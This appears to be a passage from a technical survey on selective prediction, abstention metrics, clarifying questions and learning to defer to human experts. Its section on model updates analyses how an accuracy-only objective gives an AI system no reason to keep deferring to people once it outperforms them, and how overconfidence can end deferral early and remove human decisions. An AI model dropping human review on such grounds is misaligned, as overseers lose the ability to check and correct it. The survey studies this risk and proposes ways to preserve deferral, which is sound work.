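| Programming, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
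| Programming, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

Developers have since released stronger models, but the table shows how hard the task is even for an agent that asks fairly often, because an agent must find every missing fact to pass. If it finds each gap with probability 61%, independently of the others, it finds all four gaps in a typical task only 14% of the time. Asking everything at the start doesn't solve this. When Claude Opus 4.6 saw only the description of a database task and could not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

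Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask. The reward added 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, subtracted 0.1 for any other question, and at the end added the share of gaps found. After training, the model asked better questions and passed more new tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. However, this reward encourages questions even when they are unlikely to find a gap. In a task with four gaps, finding one adds 0.55 points in total, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of hitting a gap is above about 15%. A developer whose users are busy would need a larger penalty for questions that miss.

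### How quickly an answer loses its value

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of timing by removing a fact from the instructions and supplying it at a fixed point in the work. They expected the value of an answer to fall as the agent takes more actions that depend on the missing fact. If 60% of the work is already committed and irreversible, the answer can bring at most 40% of its original benefit. These are the shares of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

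| Missing fact | Never supplied | At 10% of the work | At 50% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Data source, short tool-use tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Data source, code repair | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

In the tool-use tasks, a late answer about the goal did not help. The abstract extends this to all kinds of fact and says that answers after the midpoint do more harm than good, but in code repair even very late answers helped. This may be because an agent can rewrite code it has just written. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, and in a third set of tasks, which involved office work, the timing of answers about the goal had no clear effect.

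When the models were free to ask questions during the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Who decides that an agent should have asked

Training an agent to ask requires labels for when it should have asked. Trinh and colleagues created these labels by removing facts from tasks, then checking that agents almost always failed without them. Reviewers checked every task five or six times. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question for how well it draws out the missing fact, but still relies on labels to teach the agent when to ask. These labels treat a question as necessary for every agent, although a more capable agent might work out the answer or choose a plan that doesn't depend on it.

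*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the label from results instead. The researchers copy a conversation at one point, let the agent ask a question in some copies and carry on as usual in others, and compare the average scores. If the agent succeeds in 75% of the copies with the question and 50% of the others, the gain from asking is 0.25. A small model learns to predict this gain, and the agent asks when the prediction is above zero. The researchers repeat the comparison as the agent improves, because a better agent may need the answer less or use it better. In six tests, leaving the predictor unchanged while the agent continued to train lowered scores by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

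With a 4-billion-parameter model, this method had the highest average score in all ten test settings. It scored 63.7% on travel planning, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative, though several other leads were within the variation between runs. Individual labels are noisy, so the predictor has to average over many conversations. If the agent succeeds half the time whether or not it asks, the difference in average success between two runs with the question and two without has a standard deviation of 0.5. The method also needs a user who can be replayed from the same point, so Huang and colleagues used simulated users. Unless the test penalizes questions, a threshold of zero allows any question with even a slight expected benefit, however busy the user is.

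### Too many requests

Real users pay less attention as requests accumulate, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Claude Code is a programming agent that by default asked before running commands or changing files. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the company also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

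The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the result undermines the assumption that handing over has a fixed value. Each unnecessary request makes the next one less useful, and a fixed penalty per question doesn't account for this. A workload limit doesn't fully solve the problem either, because people may not read a request properly even when they have time to answer it.

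To address this, Anthropic sent most of these decisions to an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The agent goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent asked them to approve, so they seem to examine a request more closely when it covers a whole task. An agent can include the questions it already has in such a plan, but it will still have to interrupt the user about gaps it discovers later.

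## Measuring the trade between coverage and error

Two methods rarely have the same coverage, so comparing them at one point each doesn't show which is better. For example, one may have a 10% error rate at 60% coverage and the other a 12% error rate at 80%. A fair comparison shows how each model's error rate changes as it answers more or fewer cases.

### The risk-coverage curve and its summaries

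A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. To draw one, a tester sorts the cases from most to least confident, then lowers the cut-off one case at a time and calculates the share of wrong answers at each step. In the 1,000-case example, the curve is flat at 5% up to 50% coverage because the 500 easiest cases are equally reliable. It then rises to 14.4% at 80% coverage and 23.5% at 100%. On real data the left end is jagged, since one mistake among the first ten answers puts the curve at 10%.

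Researchers usually condense the curve into one number, the area under it (AURC). *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the formula for N cases:

AURC = (1/N) · Σᵢ Rᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the share of wrong answers among the i most confident. The area is therefore the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, which is 9.5% in the example.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) replaces selective risk with generalised risk, the share of all cases that receive a wrong answer. The conformal limit controls this same quantity. In the example, generalised risk is 2.5% at half coverage, 11.5% at 80% coverage and 23.5% at full coverage. Its average over all coverage levels (AUGRC) is 6.2%. AUGRC is also the probability that, of two cases drawn at random, the model is wrong on the first and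 more confident about it than about the second.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve measures only ranking. It is the same ranking score as in the RLCR results, with ties counting as half, and it is 0.81 in the example. If a is the model's accuracy on all cases, Traub and colleagues show that

AUGRC = (1 − ROC area) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)².

In the example, the total is 0.035 + 0.028. The second term would remain even with an ideal selector, so imperfect ranking accounts for slightly more than half of the total.

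The last of the common measures is utility, the score from the first section. It is the number of correct answers minus λ for each wrong one, and it describes the model at a single value of λ instead of averaging over cut-offs.

### What each measure hides

Suppose another model is right on 92% of the same 1,000 cases but assigns 92% confidence to every one, so its selective risk is about 8% at any coverage.

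| | Original model | Model with equal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk at 50% coverage | **5.0%** | 8.0% |
| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 14.4% | **8.0%** |
| Selective risk at 100% coverage | 23.5% | **8.0%** |
| ROC area (higher is better) | **0.81** | 0.50 |
| AURC | 9.5% | **8.0%** |
| AUGRC | 6.2% | **4.0%** |
| Best score at λ = 3 | 400 | **680** |
| Best score at λ = 9 | **250** | 200 |

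The more accurate model has the smaller area under both curves despite its poorer ranking. The ROC area doesn't reflect that advantage, because it doesn't account for how many errors there are to rank. But the smaller areas don't make the more accurate model the better choice at every penalty. The models tie at a penalty of about 8, and at a penalty of 9 the original model is better, because it has 500 cases on which it is wrong only 5% of the time.

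To isolate ranking quality, some papers subtract the area that an ideal selector would leave. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports this excess area for language models. The excess area still depends partly on accuracy, though. With useless rankings, it is 7.7% for a model that is right 92% of the time and 20.5% for one that is right 76.5% of the time.

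AURC also gives heavy weight to a few confident mistakes. An error raises the selective risk at every coverage level that includes it, and does so most when the model has given few answers. Among 1,000 cases ranked by confidence, an error at rank 1 adds about 11 times as much to AURC as one at rank 500. It adds only twice as much to AUGRC, because twice as many cut-offs would include it.

An example with ten cases, ranked by confidence, shows the consequence. System A gets its most confident and its least confident answers wrong, while System B gets the answers at ranks 4, 5 and 6 wrong.

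| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **80%** | 70% |
| ROC area | **0.50** | 0.43 |
| AURC | 0.30 | **0.26** |
| AUGRC | **0.11** | 0.18 |

System B is less accurate and ranks its answers worse, but it has the better AURC. Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10, where the Deep Gamblers reserve beat a score from Monte Carlo dropout on both accuracy and ranking but had the worse AURC. They attribute this to a few confident mistakes. Of the 446 errors Deep Gamblers made, the four most confident were within the top 27% of images by confidence, and those four images were ambiguous or mislabeled. In their comparison of 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets. Heng and Soh compared scores for CLIP and EVA using average selective risk, so some of the smaller differences they found may also depend on a few confident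 errors.

As usually computed, these areas count every error equally. Suppose two medical chatbots each give ten answers, with mistakes at ranks 2 and 9. The first chatbot gives a wrong drug dose at rank 2 and a wrong clinic address at rank 9, and the second makes the same mistakes in the opposite order. Their curves are identical, but if only the top eight answers are released, only the first chatbot gives out the wrong dose. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that AURC gives such systems the same score, and that it can rank two systems in the opposite order to a measure that weights errors by severity. Generalised risk can also weight errors by severity, provided someone has put numbers on it.

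None of the three areas detects poor calibration either, because they depend only on the order of the confidence scores. To catch it, a tester has to score the decisions the system actually makes.

### A procedure for comparing systems

The designer should set the error penalty before anyone has seen the results. Otherwise it's easy to settle on the penalty at which a favoured method wins. If the designer is unsure which penalty to use, reporting scores at penalties of 1, 3 and 9 is more informative than averaging over every possible cut-off, including cut-offs nobody would use.

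The systems should then answer the same share of cases. If one has 10% risk at 60% coverage and another has 12% at 80%, the tester can raise the second system's cut-off until it also answers 60%. If the systems only answer or abstain, with no score to apply a cut-off to, the tester can look at the second system's extra answers instead. Per 100 cases, the first system makes 6 errors and the second makes 9.6, so the extra 20 answers contain 3.6 errors and 16.4 correct answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, the second system scores higher whenever the penalty for an error is below about 4.6 points.

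Every comparison should include an "always abstain" baseline, because it takes no work to build and can still win, as it did on NQ-Open. Abstaining at random is another useful baseline, as in the R-Tuning results.

Cut-offs need to be set on different data from the final test. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* sets a cut-off for each of several target risks, then averages the gaps between the target risks and the actual risks on new questions. If targets of 5%, 10% and 15% produce actual risks of 7%, 11% and 15%, the average gap is 1 percentage point. The direction of each gap also matters, since exceeding the target risk is more dangerous than staying below it.

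Every figure needs a margin of error. With 25 errors in 500 answers, the 95% interval for selective risk runs from about 3% to 7%. For areas and scores, a tester can use the bootstrap, which draws new test sets of the same size from the original one, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the measure on each. Traub and colleagues used 500 such draws. When comparing two systems, using the same draws for both removes some of the variation due to easy or hard questions. The bootstrap doesn't capture differences between training runs, so these need a separate check. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) reports AURC separately for each of five splits of its data, with the mean and spread. According to the paper, pooling the five sets of predictions can give an appreciably different area, because the confidence scores were rescaled differently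 in each split.

Finally, someone has to check the grader. Suppose a grader marks 5% of correct answers as wrong. On the 500 easiest cases, that turns 25 errors into about 49 and nearly doubles the selective risk. At λ = 9, the score falls from 250 to about 13. Confident answers marked wrong are the best place to start, as the CIFAR-10 labels show and the human review in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* suggests. But the reviewer should also sample answers marked correct, because checking only the errors can raise the score but never lower it.

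### Coverage and error in frontier models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes enough data to estimate how leading language models trade coverage against error. Its AA-Omniscience test consists of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and its net score uses an error penalty of 1. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that only three models scored above zero when the test launched.

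The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It divides wrong answers by all questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained. Write a for accuracy on all questions and h for the hallucination rate. Leaving partial answers aside,

- share of questions answered wrongly = h(1 − a)
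- coverage = a + h(1 − a)
- selective risk = h(1 − a) / [a + h(1 − a)].

A model with an accuracy of 68.4% and a hallucination rate of 70% gives wrong answers to 0.70 × 31.6% = 22.1% of all questions. Its coverage is 90.5%, and 24.4% of its answers are wrong. The 70% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, not among all its answers.

Those figures closely match the results of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which has the highest accuracy on the current board (68%) and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Its accuracy, calculated from the equations, is about 59%. The table shows the same responses scored under three penalties.

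| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Coverage | 90% | 63% |
| Selective risk | 24% | 7% |
| Score at λ = 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score at λ = 3 | 2 | 45 |
| Score at λ = 9 | −130 | 18 |

Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 10 fewer correct answers than Claude Fable 5.1 and 17 or 18 fewer wrong ones, so it loses 0.56 correct answers for each error it avoids. It is therefore the better choice whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.56 times the credit for a correct one. Above a penalty of about 3 times that credit, Claude Fable 5.1 would score higher by abstaining on every question, though it might abstain more if the question stated such a penalty.

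The two models have different coverage, and we have only one point on each model's curve, so the comparison doesn't show which is better at recognising its own mistakes. If Claude Fable 5.1 could rank its answers perfectly, it could cut its coverage to 63% and make no errors. If it could rank them no better than chance, its selective risk at that coverage would still be 24%. Confidence scores for each answer would show which model is better at recognising its mistakes.

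The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model with 68 correct answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions learns the answers to five of the questions it used to skip. It still gives 22 wrong answers, but h rises from 22/32 = 69% to 22/27 = 81%. This also affects the company's overall Intelligence Index, in which accuracy counts for 10% and 1 − h for 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In this example, their combined contribution falls from 8.4 points to 8.2, while the net score rises from 46 to 51.

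A low hallucination rate can also be nearly meaningless, since a program that always abstains would have a rate of zero. On an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, 1%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly on the original version of the test, compared with 65.4% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. The hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, but the formula gives a selective risk of 26% for the newer model and 25% for the older. The newer model gave 1.8 more correct answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so its net score didn't change. At any penalty above 1, the older model was slightly better.

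OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol at every penalty for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that its hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 percentage points higher. It therefore gave about half as many wrong answers and more correct ones.

Scores from the two versions of the test aren't comparable. The original had 6,000 questions. In October 2026 the company cut the set to 3,000. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected some questions, and added others. Most models scored lower on the new set, but Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 43 to 46, and we can't tell from that rise whether the model changed.

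Even within one version, small gaps in net score mean little. If the 3,000 questions were a random sample, a net score of 46 would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so Claude Opus 5.5's score of 48 isn't clearly better. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades the responses. If it wrongly rejected 3% of Claude Fable 5.1's correct answers, the reported net score would be about 4 points too low. Partial answers add a little more uncertainty, and presumably explain why the formula gives Claude Fable 5.1 a coverage of 91.0% on the original test when it attempted 93.4% of questions.

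### Averages that hide groups

Abstention can improve results on average while doing little for some groups of people or making their results worse. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five datasets where models tend to rely on misleading cues. In one, the model is trained to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so the model learns to rely partly on the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, including the untreated patients a hospital most needs to find.

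Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. On MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the lowest-accuracy group and from 77% to 95% in the next-lowest. Abstention cut the next-lowest group's error rate by more than three-quarters but the lowest-accuracy group's by less than a third, so the accuracy gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20. On three other datasets, the lowest-accuracy group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On CelebA, which tests recognition of hair colour in photographs of celebrities, that group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

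A higher cut-off keeps confident errors along with confident correct answers. Jones and colleagues give each case a margin, equal to the model's confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Raising the cut-off removes both correct and incorrect cases with margins near zero. They prove that, when the margins follow a bell-shaped distribution, abstention raises a group's accuracy if the model was right on more than half of the group before abstaining, and lowers it otherwise.

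In one example, the margins of two groups follow normal distributions with means of 1 and −0.25, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model answers only when its confidence is at least 1.

| | Accuracy on all cases | Coverage after abstaining | Accuracy on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with mean margin 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| Group with mean margin −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a hypothetical one that gives the same numbers of correct and wrong answers but spreads them across groups at random. The real models did considerably worse on the worst group. A model can match the hypothetical one at every cut-off only if borderline cases are much more common in the worst group than elsewhere. For example, if the model errs on 30% of that group and 10% of the others, borderline cases must be at least three times as common, which rarely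 happened in simulations.

Deferring can also widen gaps, even if the expert is fair. In the hate speech test that Mozannar and Sontag ran, they compared how often harmless tweets were flagged as hateful or offensive when a language model classified them as African-American English and when it did not. These are the differences between the two false positive rates:

| System | Gap in false positive rates |
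|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.226 |
| Simulated expert, 90% accurate on both groups | 0.03 |
| Classifier and that expert, with the confidence method | 0.449 |
| Classifier and an expert less accurate on other tweets, with the confidence method | 0.151 |

Adding a nearly even-handed expert doubled the classifier's gap between groups, and Mozannar and Sontag's own loss did not reduce it significantly. They don't trace the cause, but the choice of which cases to defer could widen the gap. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 30 of 100 harmless tweets in one group and 10 of 100 in the other. If it is confident about the 30 and unsure about the 10, it defers only the 10. An expert who is right 90% of the time then clears nine, and the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 29.

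### Measuring and reducing the gaps

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to concentrate in groups with little training data, so abstention can leave these groups with fewer answers. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that coverage is equal for all groups at every cut-off only if the confidence score is statistically independent of the group. It also tested scores from image models on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The margin between the two highest raw outputs did well in Heng and Soh's tests, but here it produced larger gaps in coverage between groups than the highest output alone for all three models. On another dataset, neither score consistently gave more equal coverage.

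Abstention rates can be similar across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether pupils will answer mathematics questions correctly. When the models abstained on 20% of cases overall, the rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender group. It rose with age, from 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in years 9 to 11, probably because older pupils get harder questions. The paper doesn't treat this difference as unfair. Equal abstention rates don't guarantee equal error rates among the predictions a model does make, so an audit needs to measure both.

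The most direct remedy is to make the classifier equally accurate on all groups before it abstains. Jones and colleagues did this with group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model to reduce the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. Abstention then improved accuracy for the worst group on all five datasets, at close to the rate expected if the answers were spread across the groups at random. The method requires a group label for each training case, which developers often don't have.

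A model can also abstain for reasons other than uncertainty. The method in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) withholds uncertain predictions as well as those that fit a pattern of discrimination, so that a person can review them. On data about reoffending in Wisconsin, it reduced differences between demographic groups in false positives, false negatives and the overall rate of positive decisions. The reductions were larger when it withheld every prediction that fitted such a pattern, without first checking how the model treated similar people. Abstaining can also make it possible to meet fairness criteria, such as equal error rates across groups, that a classifier cannot always meet if it must decide every case. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 proof of this limit by Schreuder and Chzhen.

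Madras and colleagues added a penalty for unequal error rates to the training loss for systems that defer. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that existing medical imaging benchmarks don't test fairness, deferral and limits on staff time together. A hospital would have to test all three together on its own cases.

Setting a separate confidence cut-off for each group can equalise coverage or bring each group's risk below a limit, but only if higher confidence means higher accuracy within the group. In the worst group on CelebA, higher confidence meant lower accuracy, so raising the cut-off would have made the model's answers for that group less accurate.

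Bounding the error rate for a small group also takes a larger test set than bounding the average. A group that makes up 5% of 1,000 test cases has 50 members, and at half coverage the model answers for about 25 of them. Even if all 25 answers are right, the binomial certificate can only bound the group's error rate at 11% with 95% confidence. Certifying a 5% bound would take 59 answers, all correct, or about 2,400 test cases at the same proportions.

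## When the data, the model or the expert changes

A developer chooses a confidence threshold using past cases, one version of the model and, if the system defers, one expert's past answers. The expected error rate holds only while the mix of cases, the model and the expert's behavior stay the same. The binomial certificate and the conformal limit also assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so neither applies if the new cases are harder.

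### When the cases change

In the 1,000-case example, a model that answers only the 500 easiest cases has a selective risk of 5%. Suppose 400 of those cases are routine, with a 98% chance of a correct answer, and the other 100 are less routine, with an 83% chance. The model then makes 8 + 17 = 25 errors. Suppose also that the model's confidence matches these figures and that the developer has set the cut-off at 80%.

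Either of two changes could roughly double that number. The mix could shift so that the 500 answers cover 250 cases of each kind. Or the mix could stay the same while 100 of the routine cases come from a new scanner, where the model is right only 73% of the time but its confidence stays at 98%.

| | Average confidence | Errors in 500 answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cases | 95% | 25 | 5% |
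| Fewer routine cases | 90.5% | 47.5 | 9.5% |
| New scanner | 95% | 50 | 10% |

The first change lowers the average confidence, so a developer can notice it without labels. The 5% limit no longer holds, but each decision is still sound. At an error penalty of 4, the threshold is 80%, so an answer with an 83% chance of being right is still worth giving. The new scanner breaks Chow's rule as well as the limit, because the model now gives answers whose true chance of being right is below the threshold. A developer can detect this only with correct labels for some of the new cases.

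Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, measured the problem on BERT, a language model. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and another set, such as trivia or news questions. The model was right on 81% of the SQuAD questions and on 18% to 48% of the others, depending on the set. When its confidence was 60%, it was right on about 80% of SQuAD questions and 45% of unfamiliar ones. A single confidence cut-off therefore withheld too many answers to familiar questions and released too many to unfamiliar ones.

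Their remedy was a small classifier, called a calibrator, that predicts whether an answer is right. It uses the lengths of the passage and the answer and the five highest softmax outputs. They trained it on questions from SQuAD and from a third dataset that was not used in the test.

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 48.2% | 21.1% |
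| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and a third set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Ideal selector | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At 80% accuracy, about two-thirds of the gain came without any unfamiliar training data. The coverage figures come from curves drawn on the test questions, so they show that the calibrator ranked answers better, but not that a developer could have hit 80% accuracy with a cut-off chosen in advance. When Kamath and colleagues used 2,000 labelled questions from the new source, retraining the question-answering model on them worked better than training a calibrator.

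Later tests of cut-offs chosen in advance have had mixed results. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) set a 10% limit on selective risk and tested language models in nine changed settings, three times each. One system that abstained when uncertain kept its average risk at 6.4% with one model and 4.8% with another, but exceeded the limit in 5 and 3 of the 27 tests. A conformal method answered more questions but exceeded the limit in 14 and 9 tests, since it was not designed to control selective risk. The selector that learned from TriviaQA also let through too many wrong answers on NQ-Open. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) had better results when it moved cut-offs from one test of long factual writing to another. Error rates stayed broadly on target, though the two tests were similar in kind.

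Choosing a strict threshold for safety can make the model useless. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), thresholds set using hard examples made the models abstain on every easy one. Thresholds set using easy examples let them answer all the easy ones, with an error rate of 0.8%. Better confidence scores, such as those of Heng and Soh, can improve the ranking of unfamiliar cases, but the developer still needs labelled cases of the new kind to choose the right threshold.

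### When the model improves

In the 1,000-case example, the best rule was to defer the hardest group, where the expert was right twice as often as the model. Suppose an update improves the model on all three groups while the expert stays the same.

| Group | Model before | Model after | Expert | Best decision before | Best decision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 500 | 95% | 97% | 90% | Answer | Answer |
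| Middle 300 | 70% | 85% | 60% | Answer | Answer |
| Hardest 200 | 40% | 82% | 80% | Defer | Answer |

The updated model makes 904 correct decisions by itself, but the system would make 900 if the model still deferred the hardest group. A rejector that maximises accuracy will therefore never defer.

Deferral of this kind lasts only while the expert is more accurate than the model on some inputs. The training objective penalizes errors but includes no reward for having a person decide, so it gives the system no reason to accept human decisions once the model is more accurate on all inputs. Adding a penalty for using the expert's time makes deferral end sooner.

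Models have already outscored doctors on some tests. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written cases, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. But a higher average isn't enough to justify ending deferral. Suppose the hardest group includes 50 patients whom the expert diagnoses correctly 94% of the time, perhaps by examining them in person, and the updated model only 70% of the time. Deferring those 50 to the expert raises the total number of correct diagnoses from 904 to 916.

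Deferral can also end too early. Suppose an intermediate version of the model is right on 77% of the hardest group, but its confidence is 81%. The expert, at 80%, would do better, but the system stops deferring any of the group's 200 cases. This loses only 6 correct decisions. In general, if a model overstates its chance of being right by at most 4 points, it can wrongly keep a case only when the expert's lead is smaller than that, so little accuracy is lost. But in this example, the 4-point error also means that people no longer make a fifth of all decisions, and the system gets no new expert answers on those cases that could reveal the mistake.

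Developers seldom publish the figures needed to catch such an error. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the technical reports of major models released after GPT-4, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found that none included calibration measurements. Anyone who relies on a model's confidence therefore has to measure its calibration after each update.

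The rejector needs refitting too, because it learned where the old model was weak. Suppose an update raises accuracy on the hardest group from 40% to 82% but lowers it on the easiest group from 95% to 88%, with no change in the middle group. The old rejector keeps sending the hardest group to the expert, and the system makes 810 correct decisions, fewer than the 814 the model would make alone. If there were enough staff, a refitted rejector would send the easiest group to the expert instead, and the system would make 824 correct decisions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that predicts, across models and tasks, which items an update will make the model get wrong, so a developer has to test the new version directly.

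If the expert hasn't changed, the developer can do some of this testing with little effort by running the new model on stored cases and comparing its outputs with the expert's old answers. Records from daily operation are less useful because they contain expert answers only for the deferred cases, a gap that Leitão and colleagues described.

### Keeping deferral on purpose

An organisation that wants people to keep making some decisions can require it by rule or add a preference for it to the loss. Mozannar and Sontag allow a penalty for consulting the expert, but the loss can instead include a penalty *a* for each case the model decides alone. The system then defers whenever the model's lead over the expert is at most *a*. For the updated model, that lead is 7 percentage points on the easiest group, 25 on the middle group and 2 on the hardest.

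| Cost of acting alone, in errors | Cases deferred | Coverage | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% | 904 |
| 0.05 | Hardest 200 | 80% | 900 |
| 0.10 | Hardest 200 and easiest 500 | 30% | 865 |
| 0.30 | All | 0% | 790 |

With a small penalty, the expert still handles the hardest cases, and the system makes 4 fewer correct decisions per 1,000. Doubling the penalty reduces correct decisions by another 35 per 1,000, because the system now also defers the easiest cases, where the model outperforms the expert by less than in the middle group. The easiest cases may not be the ones that most need a person's attention.

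A fixed cost only postpones the end of deferral. If the model later reaches 99% on the hardest group, its lead there is 19 points, and a cost of 0.05 no longer has any effect. A rule that always sends those 200 cases to the expert would still preserve deferral, but it would lose 38 correct decisions instead of 4. The organisation then has to decide whether human control of those cases is worth 38 extra errors, which accuracy figures alone can't settle.

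### When the expert changes

People's accuracy can change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou et al. also found nine CIFAR-10H annotators whose accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the attention checks.

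Their method adds a memory to the rejector by using a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. With each image, the network also receives whether the expert was right on the last deferred case with a known outcome. Mou and colleagues trained it on simulated experts who followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators over 50 images. System accuracy rose from 90.4% with an ordinary rejector to 93.7% for the first, from 91.5% to 93.7% for the second and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the third. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, but with only 200 answers per annotator, the smallest gain could have been chance.

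Most of the improvement came from learning when in a session each annotator tended to get worse. Hiding all feedback about the expert's answers reduced performance by at most 0.4 points. Feedback matters more if the expert stops following the usual pattern, but even when one simulated expert's accuracy suddenly fell by 15 points, feedback added only about 0.6 points. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models accuracy as a function of workload. Under such a model, each deferred case can make the expert less reliable on the next ones, so the system has to consider the whole shift.

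A system that rarely defers cannot detect when a tired expert has recovered. If the expert's last few observed decisions were wrong, the system handles the cases itself and gets no new observations of the expert. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by choosing the decision-maker at random in a small share of cases. Its algorithm learns as cases arrive, handles experts who come and go, and requires feedback only on whether the chosen decision-maker was right. In one version, the random share falls from 10% at the 1,000th case to 1% at the millionth. Under certain assumptions, the system's average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule of the same type.

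This method has two problems for hospital use. It chooses at random among the model's possible answers as well as the experts, so some patients would get a random diagnosis. Choosing at random only among competent experts would avoid that. The share of random choices also shrinks over time, which makes the system slower to detect a late change, so a constant share would be safer for long use.

When new staff join, the system has no record of their answers. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train a rejector on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one from a small "context set" of cases that person has answered. One version uses these answers to fine-tune a model of a typical expert. Another summarises them in a list of numbers, which the rejector takes as input with each case. This second version can give more weight to the expert's answers on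 similar cases.

Suppose that, on some type of case, half of all doctors are right 90% of the time and the other half 60%, while the model is right 78% of the time. A rejector given only the doctors' average accuracy, 75%, never defers. A rejector that is also given the group of the doctor on duty defers only to the more accurate half, which raises average accuracy from 78% to 84%. Twenty labelled answers from a doctor are enough to identify their group about 95% of the time. Detecting smaller differences takes far more data, and measuring one doctor's accuracy to within 3 percentage points takes about 700 answers. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* reduces the need for training data by predicting the answers each expert would have given. Both methods assume that new experts resemble those in the training data.

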